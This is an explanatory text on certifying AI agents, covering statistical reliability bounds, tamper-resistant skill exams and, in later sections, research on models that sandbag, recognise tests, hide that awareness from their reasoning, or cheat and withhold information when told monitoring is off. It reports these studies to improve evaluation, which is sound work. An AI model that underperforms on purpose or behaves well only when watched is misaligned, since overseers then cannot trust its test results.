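Testing can support a claim of one error in 200 or even 1,000, but some requirements are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined a standard requirement for aircraft control, a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies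 at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

Agents have an advantage here, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies without waiting for customers. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can be sped up this way. A program that receives one input a month in service, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. They add that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it. To support a claim that the refund agent makes one error in a million requests, testers would need about 3 million requests without an error. Even at ten cents each, these would cost $300,000, and any change to the agent could make the result obsolete.

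Littlewood and Strigini ask what a person should expect after watching a program run without failure for a time t₀. They begin with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. The probability that the program survives a further time t is then

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only even odds of running for another 1,000.

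The equivalent formula for separate tasks is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the probability that an agent with n straight passes will also pass the next m. By this formula, 200 correct refunds in a row are good evidence about the next refund but very weak evidence about the next year of refunds. The next one has a 201/202, or 99.5%, probability of being correct. The probability that the next 200 are all correct is about 50%, and for the next 40,000 it is 0.5%.

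One objection is that nobody starts from such ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the flat prior is unrealistic, so they also work out what an observer would have to believe before the test. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already believe that the program has a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The test hardly changes this belief, so most of the final confidence comes from whatever justified the initial belief.

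A vendor's earlier successes could justify some confidence in its next agent, but less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts and there is no other evidence, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten agents that all met their targets, the vendor's eleventh would have a 92% chance of meeting its own, assuming that it is similar to the others. Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of similarity between programs.

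Fixing the faults that tests reveal improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control system, engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely cause them. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can rule that out.

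It is often better to design the system around an agent so that nobody has to rely on the agent being extremely reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its tests, so achieving a lower risk required separate safeguards. A $100 limit built into the payment tool is a similar safeguard for the refund agent, and it lets the shop accept ordinary evidence of the agent's reliability.

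### Detecting a change by re-testing

All these bounds describe the agent as it was during the test. If it later gets worse, periodic re-testing will find out only after a delay. Suppose tests come every T days and each one catches a particular change with probability p. The change can happen at any moment between two tests, so the wait for the next test averages T/2. It takes an average of 1/p tests to catch the change, and each test after the first adds T days. The mean delay is

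T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

This assumes that the change is sudden and permanent, and that every test uses new tasks. If the laboratory repeats the same tasks, it may never notice a fault that affects only other kinds of request.

Suppose the laboratory re-tests the refund agent every 30 days with 100 requests, and its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. The number of failures the laboratory tolerates makes a large difference:

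| Failures allowed | Chance of catching the change | Mean delay | Chance of failing a sound agent (1% failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 15 days | 63% |
| 1 | 96% | 16 days | 26% |
| 2 | 88% | 19 days | 8% |
| 3 | 74% | 25 days | 2% |

A rule that tolerates no failures almost always catches the change, but it also rejects a sound agent almost two times in three. Allowing two failures still gives a sound agent a 63% chance of failing at least once over 12 monthly tests, though it seems a fair compromise for a single test. A longer test reduces both errors. With 300 requests and eight failures allowed, the laboratory catches the change 97% of the time and fails a sound agent in 0.4% of tests, which gives that agent about a 4% chance of failing at least once in a year.

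Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the failure rate rises only from 1% to 2%, the 300-request test catches it 15% of the time, and the mean delay before detection is about six months. A shop with 100 requests a day would have about 184 extra mistakes before the laboratory notices, compared with about 64 if the rate jumps to 5%, because the smaller decline lasts so much longer. More frequent tests or alarm rules on the agent's live work could shorten the delay, but each extra check adds another chance of a false result.

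### How repetition produces false passes

Repeated testing can also let bad agents through. An agent that fails 1% of requests has a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. If its vendor submits it 20 times without improving it and keeps the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The same thing happens when many vendors each take the test once. Among 100 agents that all fail 1% of requests, about five will pass, and customers see only those five certificates. If good agents are rare, agents that passed by luck can make up a large share of certificate holders.

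A third source of error is stopping early. An examiner may check the score after every task and end the exam as soon as the result seems convincing. An ordinary 5% significance test is valid for one check of a sample of fixed size. With hundreds of checks, a lucky streak is likely to push the score past the significance threshold at some point, and the examiner then stops before later results can offset it.

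Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, measured these errors in simulations and designed an exam that controls all three. The exam certifies a skill rather than a whole agent, by testing whether an agent does better with the skill than without it. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. One public directory advertises more than 276,000 skills. An earlier benchmark tested 98 skills and found no significant effect for 92 of them.

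In the simulations, useless skills passed a standard test at the 5% level about 5% of the time if the examiner checked the results once, and between 20% and 34.5% of the time if the examiner checked after every task. In a simulated library where 94% of skills had no effect, 52% of those that passed a fixed-length test were useless, although each test was valid by itself.

### Exams with hidden variants

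The design begins with a program that can generate many versions, or variants, of a task, together with a way to grade each one automatically. Neither the skill's author nor the proctor who runs the exam should be able to choose the variants. A procedure called *commit and reveal* prevents this:

1. The registry records a hash of the skill in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
2. The proctor picks a secret number and logs a hash that covers both the secret and the rules of the exam, including when it may stop.
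3. A public service later publishes a random number that nobody could have predicted. The proctor combines it with the secret to produce the seed, the number from which the program generates the variants.
4. The agent attempts each variant with and without the skill, in random order.
5. The proctor reveals the secret, and anyone can check the earlier hash and regenerate the variants.

The author cannot tailor the skill to the variants, because the skill's hash is already in the log when the proctor picks the secret. The proctor cannot select convenient variants either, because the public random number does not yet exist at step 2. An abandoned exam leaves a visible commitment with no result and counts as an attempt. A dishonest proctor could still leak the secret, so the researchers suggest sharing it among several proctors or keeping it in trusted hardware.

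### The betting test

The scoring rule allows the examiner to stop at any time. It works like a series of bets that the skill helps. The examiner starts with an imaginary $1, and after each variant multiplies it by

1 + λD/2

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the result is known. With one attempt each way, D is 1 if the agent passes only with the skill, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the two results are the same. When λ is 1, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so eight wins in a row turn $1 into more than $25.

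If the skill is useless, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the examiner cannot expect to gain money. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1/20. This limit holds throughout the exam, so the examiner can check the total after every variant and admit the skill as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of admitting a useless skill. The examiner also places a second series of bets, against the skill, and ends the exam if these show that the skill clearly adds less than five percentage points. This saves work and cannot increase false admissions.

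Resubmission needs a further rule, because a 5% risk of passing a useless skill on each attempt adds up. Chettupalli and Dingari divide a total risk of 5% among all the attempts an author might make with versions of the same skill. The first attempt gets 2.19%, the second 0.72%, the third 0.38%, and so on. The money therefore has to reach about $46 on the first attempt and $139 on the second. Over 20 submissions, a useless skill passed at least once 42.4% of the time without this rule and 2.4% of the time with it.

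A separate budget covers the whole registry and keeps the expected share of useless skills among those admitted below 5%. It gives each exam a risk level that rises with the number of skills already admitted. The exam then uses the stricter of this level and the one that protects against resubmission. In simulations of a registry that had already held 50 exams, the registry-wide level was almost always the stricter one, so protection against resubmission required almost no extra testing from honest authors. In a new registry, however, a typical helpful skill needs about 18 more variants on a second attempt than on a first, and about 61 more on a tenth.

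To estimate how much testing certification would take in total, the researchers resampled the results of SkillsBench, a public benchmark of 87 skills. The median helpful skill needed 56 variants to pass a single exam, or 135 with the error budget spread across the library. The benchmark has only 18 paired results per skill. A one-off analysis of the finished benchmark certified 21 skills, but a registry that tested them as they arrived would have admitted 2.4 on average. The estimates treat results from different models and scaffolds as if they were different variants of a task, which may not be accurate. They are also optimistic because they include only skills that already appeared to help.

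The credential links the skill's hash, the exam rules, both sets of transcripts and the decision. Anyone can grade the recorded answers again and recompute the bets, which takes 0.05 seconds for a 600-variant exam. Changing one recorded grade makes the check fail. With an ordinary signed score, the shop has to trust the issuer's arithmetic. But the recomputation does not prove that the named model wrote the transcripts. The credential is also stronger evidence that the skill helps than of how much it helps, because exams stop when the evidence looks strong. For a true improvement of five points, the average estimate at admission was 67% too high.

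### Live trials

Chettupalli and Dingari tried the full procedure with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, using some of their own skills and some from other authors. A placebo was a text of similar length that contained none of the skill's specific rules.

| Text added to the agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|
| Two helpful skills by the researchers | Admitted after 28 and 52 variants | Admitted after 29 and 50 |
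| Published skill for academic references | Admitted after 72 | Admitted after 64 |
| Published skill for news style | Admitted after 13 | Admitted after 16 |
| Published skill for describing code changes | Admitted after 11 | Admitted after 12 |
| Placebo for news style | Admitted after 44 | Admitted after 68 |
| Three published maths skills | Refused | Refused |
| Maths skill with deliberately wrong advice | Refused after 29 | Not admitted after 600 |

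A skill containing answers to 300 public examples also failed the exam. The answers were useless because the real variants came from a new seed. A placebo failed too, even though the researchers resubmitted it five times.

The exam measures whether a text raises the pass rate, regardless of why it does so or what its author intended, so the placebo was correctly admitted. The placebo gave general advice about journalism, and with it Haiku passed nine of 44 variants instead of one. The researchers suspect that the advice prompted the models to use conventions they had already learned. The deliberately wrong maths advice even helped Nemotron slightly, apparently because its short rules kept the model from running out of space in long calculations.

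These trials show that the procedure can run on real models for a few dollars, but they are a narrow test of whether it can recognise good skills. Skills passed only on task families that the researchers had built. On the one family from elsewhere, Google DeepMind's generator of maths questions, no published skill helped and no skill passed the exam. In a further trial on the SkillsBench tasks, software failures left only 29 of 87 tasks usable, and again no skill passed.

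The guarantee also depends on running the agent with and without the skill at the same time. If the examiner reuses old results for the agent without the skill to save money, and the underlying model has improved since then, the skill gets credit for the model's improvement. In simulations of this mistake, every scoring rule admitted a useless skill between 65% and 99% of the time, and the betting test did so 66% of the time. A model update during an exam that affected only the runs with the skill raised the betting test's false admissions to 15.5%, and better statistics would not have prevented either error.

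### From skills to whole agents

Chettupalli and Dingari note that any certification that allows retries faces the same problems. Hidden variants, limits on resubmission and recomputable decisions can carry over to the refund agent with little change. A program can generate refund tasks by varying the orders and policies, and can then check the final records. The laboratory would have to log a fingerprint of the whole agent before committing to the exam.

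An update fits the existing design well because the laboratory can run the old and new versions side by side on the same requests. But the comparison needs more thought, since it works only while the old version is still available. A vendor whose model provider has retired that version would have only out-of-date results to compare against.

A first certificate has no older version for comparison, so the laboratory has to test the agent against a fixed standard, which the betting method also allows. To test a claim of at most one error in 200, the examiner bets on each pass at odds that would be fair if the agent failed exactly once in 200 requests. If the examiner stakes all the money each time, turning $1 into $20 takes 598 straight passes, the same number as in the simple bound, but one failure loses everything. If the examiner stakes half each time, reaching $20 takes 1,194 straight passes,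 and each failure adds about 276 to the passes needed. An agent that errs once in 1,000 requests would then need about 1,650 requests on average, but it would almost certainly qualify eventually. The same agent would have a 45% chance of failing the fixed exam of 598 requests.

Other weaknesses of the skill exam may be worse for agents. The limits on resubmission work only if the registry recognises a returning product, but a vendor could disguise one by changing a few instructions and applying under another company's name. The certificate also covers only the kinds of task the generator can produce.

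## Experiments on agents that hold back or behave for the test

The bounds on an agent's failure rate hold only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it will at work. An agent that holds back during the test can appear unable to do something it can do, but it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. An agent that behaves well only when tested can appear more reliable than it is, or appear to stay within a limit that it may exceed at work.

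Many experiments on these problems use *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have trained or instructed to misbehave. The researchers know what is wrong with each model, so they can check whether an examiner finds it.

### The sandbagging auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether skilled examiners can catch a model that holds back, or sandbags. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the main game, a red team of three or four people prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to work out which ones.

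The red team trained each sandbagger to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, a technique called *password-locking*. This was done so that anyone who knew the password could prove the model had the hidden ability. One model, Cedar, held back on many kinds of test. Another, Oak, held back only on hacking challenges, and its password was a prompt whose tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The red team trained both models to imitate a real, weaker model, which made their mistakes look honest. It also gave two of the honest models odd habits to attract suspicion.

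The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train them, and classified two correctly.

| Model | What the red team built | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before training | After training |
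|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to call a model a sandbagger. Even so, it made a serious mistake in the first phase, when it concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It had mainly tried many prompts and looked for a jump in scores, but prompting raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's. The team also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probes correctly pointed to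 Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives that the red team had taught Baobab and Oak, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The blue team misjudged Yew because it looked larger than it was. Yew was a copy of the small, honest model that the team was using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to perform better, so it took Yew's ordinary failures as evidence of sandbagging.

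Training worked much better than prompting. The blue team took a transcript of a stronger model solving one task from the test and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. This restored Cedar's full performance. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but after the game the researchers found that it raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. Examples from other tests helped against Cedar's broad sandbagging but not against Oak's narrow kind.

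The same training sometimes improved honest models. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, and Oak gained far more than the 13 points its password unlocked. A jump in scores is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found it much easier to bring out a model's best performance (*elicitation*) than to decide whether it was holding back (*detection*).

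An issuer of limit claims can often rely on elicitation alone. If the refund agent fails to get $500 to a customer, for example, the laboratory could write one transcript in which an agent splits the payment, train a copy of the underlying model on it, and test the copy on different orders. If the copy succeeds, either the agent was hiding the ability or a single example was enough to teach it. The laboratory can't tell which, but either way it shouldn't certify that the agent can't send the money.

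The game has several limits as evidence. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back without being trained to, and the red team built both sandbaggers from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. All the tests had clear right answers. In an easier practice game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model, so the result depends heavily on how hard the red team tries. With ten models and one blue team in total, the sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate.

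The game also does not show how often models sandbag when nobody has trained them to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sandbag when told to but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites a more recent finding that models do worse on tests that appear to concern safety than on those that appear to measure capability. That pattern would especially weaken limit claims, because a test of a dangerous ability usually looks like a safety test.

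### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise a test, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

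Some of this may reflect writing style. In a separate experiment, differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variance in scores for real transcripts, and every judge rated replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The researchers partly corrected for this. Their figures also depend on the models having answered honestly.

AUROC measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked. It does not show whether an agent would wonder during an exam if it was being tested, or whether it would then change its behaviour. Models do sometimes recognise a test unprompted. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that identified its benchmark and decrypted the answers.

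A model's ability to recognise a test and the influence of that ability on its behaviour may develop at different times. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on six models with publicly available weights and found a signal for being under test in all of them. In the Olmo models, which the researchers could compare at each stage of training, the signal was present before fine-tuning, grew during the first stage of fine-tuning and then stayed level. However, artificially altering the signal had a larger effect on the models' behaviour at each successive stage.

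### Acting on recognition

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, altered a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested to see if its behaviour would change. According to the summary in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the model acted covertly more often when this reasoning was suppressed and less often when it was introduced. Training against covert behaviour had also made the model more aware of its situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. In a joint report for the two organisations, Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that such awareness has already affected the results of tests of models' behaviour.

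A small experiment on newer models suggests that one sentence indicating a test can be enough to reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the work tentative.

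Knowing that a task is a test may affect an agent less than knowing what the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which OpenAI's agents meet a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling the agent that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also named an objective, so the two findings are compatible.

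Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what examiners usually fear. The gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified the objective. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push through a restriction it would respect at work. A poor result on those tests would exaggerate the danger.

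Anthropic has looked inside its models for the effect of test awareness on their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's investigators linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect.

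Other models show little sign of gaming tests. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) searched 13 open-weight reasoning models for one that reliably hid misconduct from its examiners and found none. The models either declined to misbehave or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being tested. Recognizing a test clearly affects some models on some tests, but the direction and size of the effect vary too much for an examiner to correct scores by a standard amount.

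### Awareness that stays out of the written reasoning

The easiest way to check for awareness of being tested is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote AISI figures that show why this is unreliable. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so an examiner who counted only those mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

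Evaluators can instead read the model's activations. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic used a method that translates activations into ordinary language and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. But it is hard to check how accurate these readings are without knowing when a model has really recognised a test.

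Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to leave both the symbol and any thoughts about tests out of its reasoning. They used the symbol in the final answer to label cases where the model recognized a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

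The researchers tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using ten probes and two other kinds of interpretability method. None consistently did better than chance. Earlier probes had succeeded at the easier task of distinguishing test prompts from other prompts. A probe can learn what test prompts look like without detecting whether the model has recognised a particular prompt as a test.

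The experiment provides weaker evidence about agents than about models answering questions, because the model used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test but in almost none of its answers on two tests of agents. It seems to have reacted mainly to questions that look like exam questions. Still, the methods failed in a setting the researchers consider easy, so an issuer should not treat a probe's failure to detect awareness as proof that an agent was unaware of the exam.

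### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to measure the difference in behaviour directly, whatever its cause. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D its rate on the same tasks under conditions that resemble real use. The Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

Each behaviour has its own differential. An agent might be equally accurate in both settings but much more polite under test.

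They also prove that the differential cannot be calculated from an averaged score. Suppose half the tasks in an assessment look like tests and half look like real use. One agent follows the refund policy every time in the first half and never in the second. Another follows it half the time in both. Both agents score 50% overall, but the first has a differential of 1 and the second has a differential of 0. The examiner has to report a score for each half to tell them apart. An ordinary exam is less informative still, because all its tasks may look like tests, in which case it provides no information about P_D.

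The consequences depend on the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four types:

| Type | When it applies | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The claim is that an agent can do something, or sets a bound that the known direction of the gap supports | The claim that the agent could do it under the test conditions, or the one-sided bound |
| Degraded | The claim gives a rate in real use, and there is a material gap | A weaker statement about the plausible range |
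| Inverted | The claim is that a rate stays on the safe side of a threshold, and the gap is larger than the margin | Only a statement about behaviour under test |
| Undetermined | Nobody can estimate the gap | A provisional claim, with a note of the evidence needed |

Their worked case concerns *scheming*, meaning covert pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend. A test finds scheming in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests that the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so ED = −0.20. Then

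P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25

The rate in real use is 25%, although the test appeared to leave a comfortable margin. The 20 points are an assumption to illustrate the arithmetic, not a measurement of any model.

A reliability claim with a strict threshold can fail because of a far smaller gap between the error rates under test and at work. The refund agent is allowed at most one wrong decision in 200, or 0.5%. If its true error rate under test is 0.1%, the claim fails once its error rate at work is more than 0.4 percentage points higher. A run of 598 straight passes shows only that the error rate under test is below 0.5%, which leaves no margin for a gap.

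If an issuer could show that its agents always behave worse under test than at work, as OpenAI's did in the study by Hsu and Arnesen, the test result would be a cautious estimate of their conduct. But the gap in that study depended on what the agents thought the test was for, so an issuer would have to establish the direction of the gap for each test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend estimating the differential by replaying the same tasks in realistic conditions and then removing suspected clues one at a time. An outside examiner can do this with ordinary access to the agent, but needs the developer's help to study its activations. Some tasks have no realistic version because they exist only as tests, and claims based on them remain undetermined. The researchers illustrate the procedure with published incidents and have not yet run a complete audit.

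### Repeating a recognisable test

Repeating an exam reduces the error that comes from luck but doesn't change the Evaluation Differential. Suppose the refund agent makes no mistakes when it recognises an exam and mishandles 2% of requests at work. It will pass a 598-request exam every month for a year. The issuer will have a record of 7,176 requests handled without a mistake, which would seem to support an error rate below about 0.04%. At a shop with 100 requests a day, the agent will make about two wrong decisions a day.

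An agent can pass the exam without recognising every exam request. If it recognises nine out of ten, makes no errors on those, and makes its usual 2% of errors on the rest, its measured error rate will be 0.2%. That is well within the shop's limit of 0.5%, but the agent's true error rate is four times the limit. Further testing will only make the issuer more certain of the 0.2%.

Fresh tasks alone do not stop an agent from recognising a test and changing its behaviour. Hidden variants keep a vendor from preparing answers, but a newly generated request can look just as artificial as earlier ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an emissions test, so they could have passed it every time it was repeated. Examiners therefore need tests that agents cannot recognise, or a way to bring out the behaviour that agents hide when they recognise a test.

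### Tests built from real conversations

An examiner can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a user's conversation with an earlier model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for misconduct. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic to see how accurately the test predicted the new model's behavior.

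The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The simulated conversations made the models suspect a test about as little as real traffic did, and much less than OpenAI's traditional tests did. When the frequency of a type of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a conventional set of difficult prompts.

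The simulation was less accurate at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, averaged over all 20 types of misconduct, its forecasts were no better than assuming the same rates as for the previous model. Its worst error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

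That matters for agents because the refund agent's next step depends on what the payment tool returns. The main study also covered only single replies in ChatGPT. The researchers found that simulating the tools could help with agents, but an examiner would have to reproduce the shop's systems closely.

The method is easiest for whoever owns the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider whether outsiders could use public conversations. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection, gave weaker but useful predictions. General chat contains few refund disputes, however, so a laboratory would do better to ask the shop for past requests with the customers' details removed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

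### More realistic environments

When real records are unavailable, an examiner can try to make an invented scenario more convincing. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, worked with Petri, a program in which one model invents a scenario and plays the users and tools for the model under test. In their method, a copy of the tested model criticises each of the examiner's moves and picks the version that looks most like real use.

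They measured success with a realism win rate, which is how often a copy of the tested model picks an audit transcript over a genuine one as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that it picked the two kinds equally often.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

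These are clear improvements, but all four models still usually picked out the audit. Running the tested model inside a real product's scaffold also helped for coding tasks. The refined audits sometimes strayed from the behaviour they were meant to test.

The researchers also tried spending a similar amount on longer audits with more attempts. On Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic of these attempts had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits of the same scenarios. The extra attempts turned up more worrying behaviour, so repetition is still useful for finding faults.

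Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests in the ordinary audits but went along with harmful requests placed inside routine work in the refined, more realistic versions. The new requests were also subtler, so this does not prove that it had been behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

Models may recognise some tests however realistic the simulated environment is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied Claude Code's tools and instructions to simulate ordinary tasks from AISI's own work. Most models could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognised scenarios as tests when these gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task.

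An examiner could probably make 200 ordinary refund requests look real, but an instruction to get $500 to a customer by any route would look odd in any setting. If dishonest customers make equally odd requests in the real shop, the agent should be just as suspicious there, and the test may still be representative. An outside laboratory can run such tests with ordinary access to the agent, though it needs detailed knowledge of the shop's software and some genuine transcripts to check that the tests are realistic.

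### Training that exposes hidden conduct

Haroen and colleagues accept that a model may recognise a test, so they try to convince it that nobody is watching. They put a notice in the prompt saying, for example, that monitoring has failed. The model may dismiss the notice as a trap, so they first train it on invented documents that make the notice credible. They then compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the notice.

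In one experiment, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant instructed to hide its interest in making sales at any cost. When the prompt said monitoring was off, it withheld damaging information from a customer in 11% of runs before the training and 90% afterwards. In another experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 cheated on coding tasks in 16% of unmonitored runs before training and 58% afterwards. It never cheated in 100 monitored attempts. Across the settings in the main results, the training widened the gap between unmonitored and monitored misconduct by 24 to 68 percentage points.

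Some notices had no significant effect, and the researchers excluded one task on which the gap shrank. Training can also change the conduct it is meant to reveal. On another set of coding tasks, cheating under monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. Two of the three models had explicit instructions to hide a goal, so the results may not carry over to a model that developed one on its own. Haroen and colleagues treat a wider gap as evidence of hidden misconduct, but they do not treat the lack of a wider gap as evidence of good conduct.

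This method and the worked-example training in the auditing game both require permission to fine-tune the underlying model. A vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to give that permission, so the laboratory would have to get it from the model's developer. The laboratory would also be examining a modified copy, whose fingerprint would no longer match the agent in the shop.

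## Passes the agent did not earn alone

An agent that behaves the same way in the test and at work can still earn a misleading pass if it gets undeclared help during the test. What counts as help is not always obvious.

### Hard cases of assistance

Help doesn't invalidate a pass if the credential lists it and the shop will have it too, because the help is then part of the agent. If the credential lists help that the shop won't have, it is accurate but describes a different system from the one the shop will use. If undeclared help continues when the agent is at work, the shop doesn't know who reads its customers' messages or what will happen if the helper leaves.

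A person who approves each step helps the agent, even though the agent proposes every action, because each refusal reveals a mistake. Suppose a shop's agent needs ten steps to issue a refund and gets each one right with probability 0.9. Alone, it completes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of refunds. If an approver catches every wrong step and the agent gets one more try, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the agent completes about 90% of refunds. The shop can expect that rate only if its own employees check every step as carefully as the approver did.

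A call to a stronger model is ordinary engineering if the product makes the same call for every customer. It becomes assistance if the vendor switches it on only for the examination. (If the provider changes the model after an honest test, that is drift.)

Memory is harder to judge, because an agent is supposed to learn from its work. Notes on how the shop treats damaged parcels will still be useful next month, but stored answers to last month's exam will help only if the laboratory repeats the questions. Zhou's fingerprint leaves out memory, so it would not reveal either kind of note. The laboratory could instead start the agent on each exam with the memory that a new customer's copy would have.

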